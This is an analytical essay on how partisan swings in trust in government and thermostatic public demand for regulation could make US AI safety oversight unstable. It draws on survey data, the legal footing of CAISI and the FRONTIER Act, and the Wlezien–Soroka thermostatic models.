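# How swings in partisan trust could make AI safety regulation unstable over time

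## The argument and the background it needs

Between 2024 and February 2026, Democrats overtook Republicans as the party more likely to doubt that the US government could regulate artificial intelligence (AI) effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president in January 2025.

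Opinion researchers have seen this kind of swap in Americans' trust in the federal government as a whole. They have also found that public demand for regulation, meaning how much more or less of it people want than exists now, tends to fall as rules tighten and rise as they loosen. AI safety regulation is the set of rules and institutions intended to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. If both patterns hold there, oversight could go through a cycle. One party's government sets it up, the other party's supporters distrust it, and the wider public comes to feel that there is enough of it or too much. Power then changes hands, the new government dismantles the oversight without losing much public support, and public demand for regulation starts to rise again.

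The argument that this will happen has five premises:

1. Trust in federal institutions follows the president's party. People who identify with that party (the in-party) trust the institutions more than people who identify with the opposing one (the out-party), and the two groups change places when the presidency does.
2. Trust in the bodies that regulate AI does so too.
3. Swings in trust, or in demand for regulation, lead to rollbacks: the repeal, weakening or non-enforcement of rules and institutions that already exist.
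4. AI oversight rests on legal instruments that are easy to undo.
5. Rollbacks leave people less safe than steady oversight would.

Evidence for one of these often does little to support the next. For instance, trust in AI regulators need not match trust in government in general. Most voters probably have no settled view of a small technical office, and those who do might see it as a laboratory rather than an arm of the White House.

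The argument depends most on the claim that swings in opinion lead to rollbacks, which is easy to assume without noticing. A new president can set off a rollback and a trust reversal (a change in which party's supporters trust an institution more) in the same month. The two would then occur together every time, even if the president followed only party doctrine and ignored opinion. To show that one leads to the other, we would need evidence that officials respond to opinion, or at least that distrust among their own supporters makes a rollback politically easier. A more trusted regulator should last longer if opinion drives rollbacks. But if elections drive them directly, building trust would achieve little, and the legal basis of the oversight would matter more.

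The premise about safety compares unstable oversight with steady oversight, so whether it is true depends on what the steady oversight would have been like. Repealing a useless rule makes nobody less safe. Someone could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that the instability in AI oversight will be mostly harmless.

### What AI safety regulation consists of

Proposals for regulating frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) use much the same components: testing, reporting, audits, incident rules and emergency powers. Most of these components appear in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. As of September, the bill had only been referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

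Testing means giving a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard. In one kind of testing, called red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. In the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to develop guidelines on red-teaming. Other tests resemble exams, such as DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The company Scale AI developed it with the government's testing center and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best got roughly 67% right, and models mostly answered even when they recognized a question as possibly dual-use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI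 partnership* (2026).

Reporting rules make developers disclose what they are building and how they manage its risks. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing those risks, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors. The bill addresses catastrophic risks, which the legislation tracker PolicyRisk describes as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

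An audit checks whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside organizations with a federal license would conduct the audits, and the very largest developers would undergo ongoing assessment. Incident rules require developers to tell the government when something has gone seriously wrong. What counts as an incident depends partly on which dangers are judged to be real. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October 2026 that would count "unsafe recursive self-improvement" as an incident. This means a model developing itself or other models without human instruction. The penalties for breaking her rules are undecided.

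Emergency powers are the strongest component. According to BillTrack50, another tracker, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A voluntary arrangement cannot provide this power, because it matters only when the developer wants to continue.

States also regulate AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared three state frameworks that all include transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, meaning that federal law would override them. Any later federal rollback would then matter more, because if the federal government kept such a law but stopped enforcing it, states could not enforce their own rules in its place.

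### CAISI

The closest thing the United States has to a federal AI safety regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that agencies had adopted the change unevenly. CAISI is still the more familiar name.

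CAISI is a regulator only in a loose sense, because it cannot order a company to do anything. It tests models, researches their security and writes voluntary guidelines. Companies take part by choice, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Participating companies give CAISI access to models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Other parts of government also test models. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency took a key role in a new voluntary testing program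 in the summer of 2026.

CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had recently become more directly involved, and that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will politicize the center's findings, while others expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could be right. The closer a testing body is to the president, the more reason voters may have to base their trust in it on what they think of the president.

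### Which legal instruments are easiest to undo

Governments can put oversight on four kinds of legal footing, and a successor finds some much easier to remove than others.

A voluntary commitment is the weakest, because undoing it takes no legal act. The company can stop complying, or the government can stop asking. Fifteen leading AI companies made such commitments to Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). Trump's version is a September 2026 accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which has since become more specific. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. But the pledges remain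 voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The next president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. Some of the work begun under an order can survive its revocation. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged that finished documents would probably survive, but that continuing programs, guidelines and regulations were more at risk. The AI Safety Institute outlived the order because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. This gives the institute little protection, since the department can also rename it, change its tasks or close it.

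An agency rule binds companies directly. To make one, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version with its reasons. To repeal a final rule, the agency has to go through those steps again, which often takes more than a year, and a court can throw out the repeal if the reasons are poor. Congress can repeal a recently finalized rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, with simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature. An unfinished rule has almost none of this protection. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make developers report their plans for training advanced models, the results of their red-teaming and their purchases of large computing clusters. Biden left office before the rule was final, and Trump's general freeze on pending regulations stopped it within days.

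A statute is the hardest to undo. Repeal requires a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote there. The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021, and the House Science Committee (2026) still treated it as current law in a hearing document after two changes of president. But the act's survival is weak evidence that statutes are hard to undo, because it mostly organizes federal agencies' own work on AI and gives few people a motive to repeal it.

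The ranking is less clear in practice, because a statute often leaves its substance to agency rules. The FRONTIER Act would put a Commerce Department official in charge of setting minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and licensing auditors, with 180 days to write the rules. A later administration could rewrite those rules without any change to the act. A government can also weaken an institution without abolishing it, by leaving its top post empty or cutting its staff.

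Much of the federal oversight of frontier models in December 2026 uses the two weakest instruments. The September accord is voluntary. So are the government reviews of new models that Trump set up by executive order around the start of June, which the congressional reporter Allison Mollenkamp described at the time. CAISI also had no statute of its own in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

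### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Polls about AI policy can measure several attitudes that are easy to confuse. *Trust in the regulator* is confidence that the government body in charge will regulate effectively. *Demand for regulation* is whether people want more or less regulation than exists now. *Approval of the president* is a judgment of the president's performance, and *concern about AI* is worry about what the technology may do.

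A Democratic voter in 2026 might think AI is moving too fast and want Congress to make audits compulsory, but expect Trump's appointees to go easy on the companies. She would score high on concern and on demand for regulation, but low on trust in the regulator. These views are consistent, and many people must share some of them. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reported that in Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, nearly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. Because those shares add up to well over 100%, at least roughly three in ten adults must hold both views.

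A drop in trust is therefore a poor guide to what people want the government to do. One person may doubt the government because she expects it to do too little, and another because he expects it to meddle, but both would give the same answer to a question about confidence. The typical doubter in 2024 quite possibly had the opposite complaint from the typical doubter in 2026.

Demand for regulation can mislead in a different way, because people answer relative to the rules already in place. Someone who has always wanted yearly audits will ask for more regulation when there are none and say that things are about right once a law requires them, though her opinion hasn't changed. Many answers about regulators may also reflect approval of the president. If people who say they distrust CAISI are only expressing their dislike of Trump, then trust in AI regulators does follow the president's party,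 but we would learn very little about how they regard CAISI.

### Why the United States is the main case

The United States fits the argument's assumptions unusually well. Two parties alternate in the presidency, so each transfer of power between them moves one party's supporters from in-party to out-party on a known date. The president appoints the heads of the departments, and most federal AI oversight depends on actions that the president and those departments take without Congress. Under coalition governments, a party may stay in office when the prime minister changes, so the reversals should be less sharp and harder to detect.

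The United States also matters because people in other countries use models built by its companies. All six companies in the September accord are American, and they include several of the main developers of frontier models. If federal oversight comes and goes with elections, users abroad are exposed to the changes without having voted in those elections.

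## Trust in government that follows the president's party

Americans' trust in the federal government follows the president's party, and the best evidence comes from the polling company Gallup. Each September, Gallup asks people how much they trust each branch, and how much they trust the government to handle domestic and international problems. It counts people as trusting if they answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Between September 2024 and September 2025, as Trump replaced Biden, trust in the executive branch rose by 83 percentage points to 92% among Republicans and fell by 78 points to 4% among Democrats, according to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*.

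Republicans' and Democrats' trust in the government to handle problems also reversed. Republican trust rose 64 points on international problems and 57 points on domestic ones, while Democratic trust on domestic problems fell from 69% to 13%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*.

Yet the share of all adults who trusted the executive branch hardly changed. It was 40% in 2024, according to International Business Times' *Trust In the Executive Branch Hits Lowest Level Ever* (2026), and 41% in 2025, according to Semafor.

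For example, take a group of 30 Republicans, 30 Democrats and 40 independents. At the 2024 rates (9% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats), about 27 of the 60 partisans would trust the executive branch, nearly all of them Democrats. At the 2025 rates (92% and 4%), about 29 would, nearly all of them Republicans. At least 48 partisans would have changed their answer, but the total would have risen by only two. Independents barely affect the result, because their trust rose by only three points. The national average therefore barely reflects one of the largest swings Gallup has recorded.

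### What has changed since the 1970s

Gallup asked these questions from 1972 to 1976 and resumed asking them in 1997. Its averages for the 1970s and the current decade show how trust has changed.

| Share who trust | In-party, 1970s | In-party, 2020s | Out-party, 1970s | Out-party, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive branch | 75% | 87% | 49% | 7% |
| The government on domestic problems | 70% | 71% | 54% | 18% |
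| The government on international problems | 82% | 76% | 64% | 20% |

Nearly all of the change is among people whose party does not hold the presidency. With the two parties weighted equally, partisans' average trust in the executive branch fell from 62% to 47%, even though the president's supporters came to trust it more. Gallup concludes that trust in government has "become contingent on which party controls the government" more than it has vanished.

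The baseline is limited, though, because both presidents between 1972 and 1976, Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, were Republicans. Republicans were therefore the in-party throughout, with Democrats as the out-party. The gap in trust between them was much smaller than it is now, but the figures don't show how trust would have moved if a Democrat had taken over. The Watergate scandal also probably lowered the in-party's trust in the executive branch in those years.

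The party effect does not explain the whole decline. On a different question, whether people trust the government to do what is right, trust had already fallen from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Independents' average trust across Gallup's five measures has also fallen by 26 points since the 1970s, compared with 35 points for the out-party and 6 for the in-party. Because independents have no party to win or lose the White House, something else must have lowered their trust.

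### The fall in trust during 2026

Gallup's next survey, in September 2026, found record lows on all five measures (Jones, 2026, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*). Trust in the executive branch fell by eight points to 33%. Trust in the government's handling of international problems fell by 12 points, and of domestic problems by five. If people simply trusted their own side and distrusted the other, trust would not have changed, because the president was the same.

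Most of the fall in trust in the executive branch must have come from Republicans and independents, because only 4% of Democrats trusted it in 2025. Even if all of those Democrats had stopped trusting it, the national figure would have dropped by less than two points. The fall is also probably too large to be sampling error, since Gallup's poll of 1,000 adults had a margin of error of four points, according to *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026).

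Other polls also found that Republicans' trust had weakened. In a Fox News poll from June 2026, 63% of Republicans said they did not trust the government, up from 48% a year earlier, The Daily Beast reported. The share of Republicans who thought government management was heading in the right direction fell from 69% in April 2025 to 51% in April 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Americans continue to disapprove of the management and operations*. By then, 31% of the people who voted for Trump in 2024 disapproved of his performance, Hartig (2026) found in *Trump’s Approval Rating Drops*.

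Trust among members of the president's party can therefore fall well before an election. The gap between the parties was still wide in a survey that ended in March 2026, in which 75% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats had at least some trust in the presidency (Shin, 2026, *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*).

### How much the swing depends on the question

Gallup describes the executive branch as headed by the president in its question, which may encourage people to rate him. Questions that don't mention him produce smaller swings. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government, asked 800 adults in the spring of 2025 whether they trusted the federal government. Trust had risen by 32 points among Republicans and fallen by only eight among Democrats, according to its report *Trust in government remains low* (2025).

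Shin found a similar difference within a single survey. Three-quarters of Republicans trusted the presidency in March 2026, but only 27% trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. The second question is stricter, which explains some of the difference. Still, many Republicans seem to have trusted the president without trusting the government he runs.

Republicans became only slightly less likely to see the government as corrupt after their party won the presidency. The share who did fell from 87% in 2024, under Biden, to 83% in 2026, under Trump, according to FiftyPlusOne, a polling publication. Among Democrats, the share rose from 57% to 91% over the same period.

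| Measure | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, later | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the executive branch (Gallup, 2025) | 9% | 92% | 82% | 4% |
| Trust the judicial branch (Washington Examiner, 2025) | 71% | 81% | 23% | 24% |
| Trust the federal government (Partnership for Public Service, 2025) | 10% | 42% | 39% | 31% |
| See government as corrupt (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) | 87% | 83% | 57% | 91% |

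The swing also depends on the agency. In a 2025 Pew poll, 78% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats viewed the National Park Service favorably, and 75% and 81% viewed the National Weather Service favorably, according to *Partisanship Reshaping Trust in Federal Institutions* (2025). The parties were far apart on the immigration enforcement agency ICE and on the Department of Justice. A year later, *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reported that more than 70% of adults viewed the Park Service and the Weather Service favorably, with positive views across the political spectrum.

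Gallup's remark that people trust institutions "only when controlled by one's preferred political party" is therefore too strong. A favorable opinion isn't quite the same as trust, and both polls took place under Trump, so they can't show whether the two groups' opinions would reverse under a Democrat. But Democrats clearly don't reject every agency that reports to a president they dislike. The agencies they still like provide familiar services and are rarely involved in party disputes. The public can also check storm forecasts every few days, but can't test the work of an agency that tries to prevent rare disasters as often.

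Trust in state and local governments differs much less by party. In September 2025, 68% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans trusted their state government, and 79% and 61% trusted their local government, according to Gallup. Democrats also trusted local government more than Republicans did in 2024, when a Democrat was president, so the gap did not reverse when the presidency changed parties. It did widen from seven points to 18, possibly because some local governments had opposed Trump's policies.

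A small national gap between the parties in trust in state government could also hide large gaps within each state that follow the governor's party. Texas Republicans and California Democrats probably trust their state governments more than their local opponents do, but a national average combines these groups, so the differences can cancel out. Gallup's samples are too small to check this state by state.

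### Why trust follows the president's party

One explanation is that people answer questions about the government by judging whoever is running it. In the 1970s, the political scientist Arthur Miller read falling trust as discontent with the political system, and Jack Citrin replied that much of it was discontent with the current leaders. Keele (2005) sided with Citrin in *The Authorities Really Do Matter*, finding in national election surveys that people trusted the government more when their own party controlled it. The Partnership for Public Service likewise reports that many people associate the federal government with elected officials and see it more favorably when their party is in charge.

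Another explanation is dislike of the other party. Democrats and Republicans live through the same economy and the same wars, so if they judged only performance, their trust should often rise and fall together. Dislike better explains why the out-party lost so much trust while the in-party lost so little. Gallup favors this explanation, and so does *Why Washington Won't Work* (Hetherington and Rudolph, 2015), which ties the collapse of out-party trust to growing hostility between the parties. In the figures that Shin takes from the book, more than 60% of each party had high trust in the federal government in the 1960s. Under Barack Obama, a Democrat, about 30% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans did.

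Few voters follow what a department does, so they may also rely on what their party's leaders say about it. The Supreme Court is a possible example. Republican approval of the court fell from 79% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, and Gallup suggested that this reflected frustration at rulings against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship, according to Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026). However, Republicans may have disliked the rulings without any cue from Trump, and the poll can't separate the two explanations.

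Each explanation probably accounts for part of the pattern, but they have different implications for a regulator. If people are judging whoever is in office, trust in a regulator with visibly independent leaders should swing much less. If people are following cues from leading politicians, independence will help only as long as those politicians leave the regulator alone.

### Whether the effect is stronger among conservatives

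*An Asymmetrical "President-in-Power" Effect* (Morisi, Jost and Singh, 2019) analyzed several large American surveys covering five decades. It found that conservatives trusted the government more when the president shared their views than liberals did when the president shared theirs. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to trust a government led by the other side. Republicans and Democrats differed in the same way. If this still holds, trust should fall further when a Democrat takes over from a Republican than when a Republican takes over from a Democrat.

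Recent polls only partly support the older finding. The Partnership's survey fits it well, with 31% of Democrats trusting the government a few months into Trump's second term, compared with 10% of Republicans in Biden's last year. Gallup's results on trust in the executive branch fit only half of it. Republicans trusted Trump's executive branch more than Democrats had trusted Biden's (92% against 82%), but Democrats were slightly less likely to trust Trump's than Republicans had been to trust Biden's (4% against 9%). On a separate Gallup measure, confidence in the presidency rose 73 points among Republicans and fell 58 among Democrats after Trump returned, as Carolina Journal reported.

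Democrats may have become more like Republicans in this respect, or Trump may be an unusual case. His administration cut federal programs and staff in 2025, which Democrats had reasons to resent whatever their usual attitude to Republican presidents. Similarly, a poll found that mistrust of federal information was higher in September 2026 than at the end of Trump's first term, and Fortune (2026) linked the rise, especially among Democrats, to his attempts to dismantle parts of the bureaucracy. One transfer of power is too little evidence to tell whether the asymmetry between the parties has gone. Either way, trust now swings enough in both parties to support the premise.

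### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

All of these figures come from surveys, and some people may use their answers to show support for their party. Researchers call this expressive responding. A Democrat who says she has no trust in the executive branch may mean only that she can't stand Trump, and she may still rely on federal food inspections.

Some people do answer survey questions to show support for their party rather than to report what they believe. After Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed people photographs of his inauguration crowd and Obama's from 2009, and asked which contained more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump's voters picked the other photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual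 Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers to factual questions reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half.

Some of the trust data also look like partisan cheering. The share of Republicans who called the federal government wasteful fell from 92% in 2024 to 69% in the spring of 2025, about two months after Trump took office. The share of all adults who denied that their own dealings with the government had been mostly positive also fell, from 44% to 33%, although few people can have had many new dealings with it in that time. But far more people answered "don't know" in the 2025 survey than before, so some of the change may come from how the survey reached or questioned them.

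The case for taking the answers seriously is stronger, in my reading of the evidence a matter of degree rather than of kind.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, also paid people for correct answers and found that cheering widened the gaps between the parties only modestly. This method can't measure cheering in answers about trust, because a question about trust has no correct answer to reward.

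Tax records are a better test of trust than polls, because reporting more income costs people money. *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion* (Cullen, Turner and Washington, 2021) compared tax records from strongly partisan American counties before and after the presidency changed hands. When a county's preferred party won the White House, its residents reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide, which suggests that they cheated less.

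The decline in trust among Republicans in 2026 also suggests that survey answers reflect more than party loyalty. Loyal supporters had good reason to keep praising the government in the months before a midterm election, yet many stopped. The 88-point gap Gallup found in 2025 probably exaggerates how differently Republicans and Democrats would treat a federal agency in practice, but some of the difference is real.

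### Trust and the willingness to bear costs

In *Why Trust Matters*, Hetherington (2005) argues that trust in government matters most when a policy asks people to make sacrifices for the benefit of others. People who benefit from a program can see what they get and need little trust to support it, while people who only pay have to believe that the money will do what officials promise. His main examples are programs to help the poor and racial minorities, where trust mainly affected support among people who would not benefit. Hetherington and Rudolph extend the argument to ideological sacrifices, arguing that a conservative needs more trust than a liberal does to accept a liberal program.

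Safety rules seem to fit this description. Their drawbacks, such as delayed products and higher prices, are fairly visible, while their main benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen. Voters can't observe that benefit, so they have to take somebody's word for it. If they distrust the government that tells them the rules work, they should be less willing to accept the drawbacks, and support should fall first among the out-party's voters.

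But this depends on who thinks they bear the burden. Rules on testing and audits fall on a handful of large companies, and a voter who worries about AI may think the rules protect her. By Hetherington's logic, she could support such rules without trusting the officials who enforce them. Trust would start to matter when the rules affected her directly, for instance if the government suspended a model she used every day at work.

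The timing of the swing also complicates the argument that distrust leads to rollbacks. A party's supporters distrust the government most when the other party holds the presidency and their own leaders have no power to dismantle anything. Once their candidate wins, they start to trust the government again, just as their leaders gain that power. In the Partnership for Public Service survey, the share of Republicans who trusted civil servants rose from 34% to 43% while Trump was reducing the number of civil servants.

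The share of those Republicans who thought presidents should be able to fire civil servants for any reason also rose, from 37% to 60% in a year. This suggests that in-party trust may mostly make supporters willing to accept what the president decides. They will probably accept his decision to close an agency, and might equally have accepted a decision to keep it.

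## Demand for regulation that moves against policy

Trust in government shifts mainly when the presidency changes hands. Demand for government action also shifts with policy, usually in the opposite direction. In 1980, for example, many Americans wanted more defense spending. President Ronald Reagan raised it sharply, and over the next several years demand for further increases fell. The political scientist Stuart Soroka describes this shift in a Niskanen Center podcast interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). He adds that after George W. Bush cut taxes in the early 2000s, fewer people thought taxes were too high.

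Researchers call this a thermostatic response. People ask the government for more regulation when they think there is too little and stop asking once they think there is enough, much as a thermostat turns on a furnace when a room is too cold and turns it off once the room is warm enough.

### The model and its two equations

The model comes from Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*. It has three quantities. P* is the level of policy the public prefers, meaning the level that the person in the middle of the range of opinion would choose. P is the level of policy the government actually provides. R is the relative preference, or how much more or less policy people want than they have:

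R = P* − P

Suppose the public would like 60 units of regulation and has 40. R is then +20. If the government adds 10 units, R falls to +10, although nobody has changed their mind about the ideal amount. If the government goes on to 70, R becomes −10 and people start asking for less. R can also rise because P* has risen, for instance after an accident makes people want stricter rules. A poll that finds growing demand for regulation can't show by itself whether the ideal amount or the actual amount has changed.

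Polls almost always measure R, because few people have an ideal level of spending or regulation in mind. Wlezien used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey that asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. He subtracted the share of people who answered "too much" from the share who answered "too little", and called the result net support. Nobody can observe P* directly, so he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a substitute for it on defense, and their expectations about the economy on social programs.

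Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, write the full model as a pair of equations that researchers can estimate. With slightly different letters, the equation for the public's response to policy is:

Rₜ = a + bPₜ + dWₜ + eₜ

Here t is the year, W contains the substitutes for P*, a is a constant and e is random error. If the public behaves like a thermostat, b is negative: more policy goes with less demand for it. The equation for the government's response to the public is:

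ΔPₜ = r + gRₜ₋₁ + hCₜ₋₁ + uₜ

ΔP is the change in policy, C records which party controlled the government the year before, r is a constant and u is random error. If policy follows demand, g is positive. h measures how party control affects policy at any given level of public demand.

The premise that swings in demand lead to rollbacks is more plausible if g is large and h is small. But a positive g doesn't prove that politicians are responding to public opinion because, as Wlezien and Soroka point out, politicians and the public may both be reacting to the same events.

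### What the tests found

Wlezien tested the public's response on American data from 1977 to 1991. When Congress raised defense appropriations by 1% after inflation, net support for more defense spending fell by 2.7 points. The response on social programs was far weaker. People responded to appropriations for welfare, but not reliably to those for big cities, education, the environment or health. They did respond to the total for all five, by about 0.2 points for each 1%. Wlezien found no reliable response on crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

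His explanation is that people can respond only to what they hear about. The news covers the defense budget heavily, but a voter is more likely to hear that Reagan cut "social programs" than what happened to any one program. AI oversight is probably more like social programs. Few voters will know how many models CAISI has tested, but many may have a sense of whether the government is getting tougher on AI companies.

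In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2004) estimated both equations for the United States, Britain and Canada, using government spending in each field.

| Country | Fields tested | Where demand moved against spending | Where spending followed demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense, welfare, health, education, environment, cities | All six | All except cities |
| Britain | Defense, health, education, transport | All four, weakly for transport | Defense and health |
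| Canada | Defense, welfare, health, education, environment, transport | Welfare and environment, weakly for defense | Welfare and health |

The British public noticed spending at least as well as the American public did, but British governments followed demand in fewer fields. Soroka and Wlezien attribute this to the parliamentary system, in which the cabinet controls legislation and is fairly unconstrained between elections. In the United States, Congress can correct a president who strays too far from public opinion. Most federal AI oversight rests on executive action, so it lacks that correction. AI policy could therefore follow public opinion less closely than American budgets do.

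Parties also had a large effect of their own. At a given level of public demand, the yearly change in defense spending (in 1996 dollars) was about $12 billion lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, while the yearly change in welfare spending was about $7.5 billion higher. American governments seem to have followed both public opinion and their own party's aims.

Soroka and Wlezien's later book, also called *Degrees of Democracy*, covers 19 policy fields in the same three countries and finds that both responses vary with how much people care about a field and how the country divides power. Pacheco's *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (2013) found that demand for more education or welfare spending fell as a state spent more, even after allowing for federal spending.

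Wlezien and Soroka's 2012 study covers total government spending in 17 countries. The public responded strongly where the central government raised most of the revenue, and hardly at all in very federal countries. They suggest that people lose track of policy when several governments share responsibility for it. The estimate of federalism's effect rests on only 31 observations from 13 countries, and it fits poorly with the clear responses in the United States, which is quite federal. Still, a voter who hears about a new state AI law and a federal rollback in the same month may struggle to tell whether regulation is increasing.

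Republicans' and Democrats' trust in the government moves in opposite directions when the presidency changes hands, but their demand for spending mostly moves in the same direction. Democrats want more spending than Republicans on most social programs, but once spending has risen, both want a smaller further increase. Wlezien told the Niskanen Center that the two groups' thermostatic responses were virtually identical.

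### Responding to the president's party

Most people pay little attention to policy, yet they still respond to it. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues propose an explanation they call the implied thermostat. Most Americans know who the president is, and enough of them know that Democrats generally want the government to do more and Republicans want it to do less. From these two facts, they can guess which way policy is moving without following it.

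Their example is the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The law also resembled a plan that Mitt Romney had introduced as Republican governor of Massachusetts. But the public saw it as strongly liberal, because a Democratic president championed it and almost only Democrats voted for it.

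This shortcut works only where the parties regularly take opposite sides, so Atkinson and colleagues divide issues into three kinds. On partisan issues, such as taxes and business regulation, demand should cycle with control of the White House. On nonpartisan issues, such as space exploration and national parks, both parties do much the same in office, so people can't infer policy from the president's party, and opinion may stay level or drift. On cultural shift issues, such as equal rights for women, racial minorities and gay people, opinion has moved in one direction for decades, as people changed their minds and younger generations replaced older ones.

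Coggins, Stimson and the same two colleagues tested the idea in an earlier paper, *Beyond the Thermostat*. For each issue, they measured how far opinion moved each year toward or away from the position of the president's party. On partisan issues, opinion moved away in 20 of the 21 series, and in about half of them the movement was statistically significant. On nonpartisan issues, it moved away in only four of ten, never by a statistically significant amount. The three equality issues also showed no clear response to the president's party.

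The researchers acknowledge that they sorted the issues by their own judgment, so the categories are open to argument. Soroka and Wlezien, for instance, had expected the public to respond on any issue it considers important. Coggins and colleagues reply that crime and Social Security matter a great deal to voters but show no thermostatic response, because the parties have offered similar policies on them.

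The movements are also small. On business regulation, the series closest to AI rules, opinion moved away from the president's party by about 0.4 points a year. That adds up to just over three points over an eight-year presidency, whereas Republicans' trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points in a single year. The average movement on environmental issues was similar, but the series was too noisy to establish that opinion was responding.

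If AI becomes a partisan issue, demand for oversight should fall under Democratic presidents and rise under Republican ones. If AI stays nonpartisan, changes of party in the White House should not make demand rise and fall. If concern about AI grows the way support for equal rights did, demand should keep rising whoever is president, and politicians who dismantle oversight will be working against that trend.

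### Policy or party

Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, tested the implied thermostat against other explanations for why demand for different kinds of social spending tends to rise and fall together. People's ideal levels of spending might change together, for instance because a growing economy makes them willing to spend more on everything. Spending might rise in several fields at once, with people responding to each field separately. People might instead respond to total spending, or simply to the president's party.

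In American data from 1976 to 2019, the economy, total social spending and the president's party all affected public support for spending on education, the environment, health and welfare. Separate responses to each field explained little of the movement in support that the four fields shared. Net support for more spending was about three points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, other things being equal. Adding the president's party to the analysis barely weakened the estimated response to spending, so people were responding to policy as well as to party. Party appeared to have a smaller effect than either spending or the economy.

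So the implied thermostat seems to be part of the explanation for spending. It may be a growing part, because Wlezien's 1995 study found no separate effect of the president's party and more recent studies do. Wlezien also suggested in 1995 that people would rely more on party where they had less information about policy. AI rules fit that description well, because journalists can report a budget's total every year but have no comparable figure for the strictness of AI oversight.

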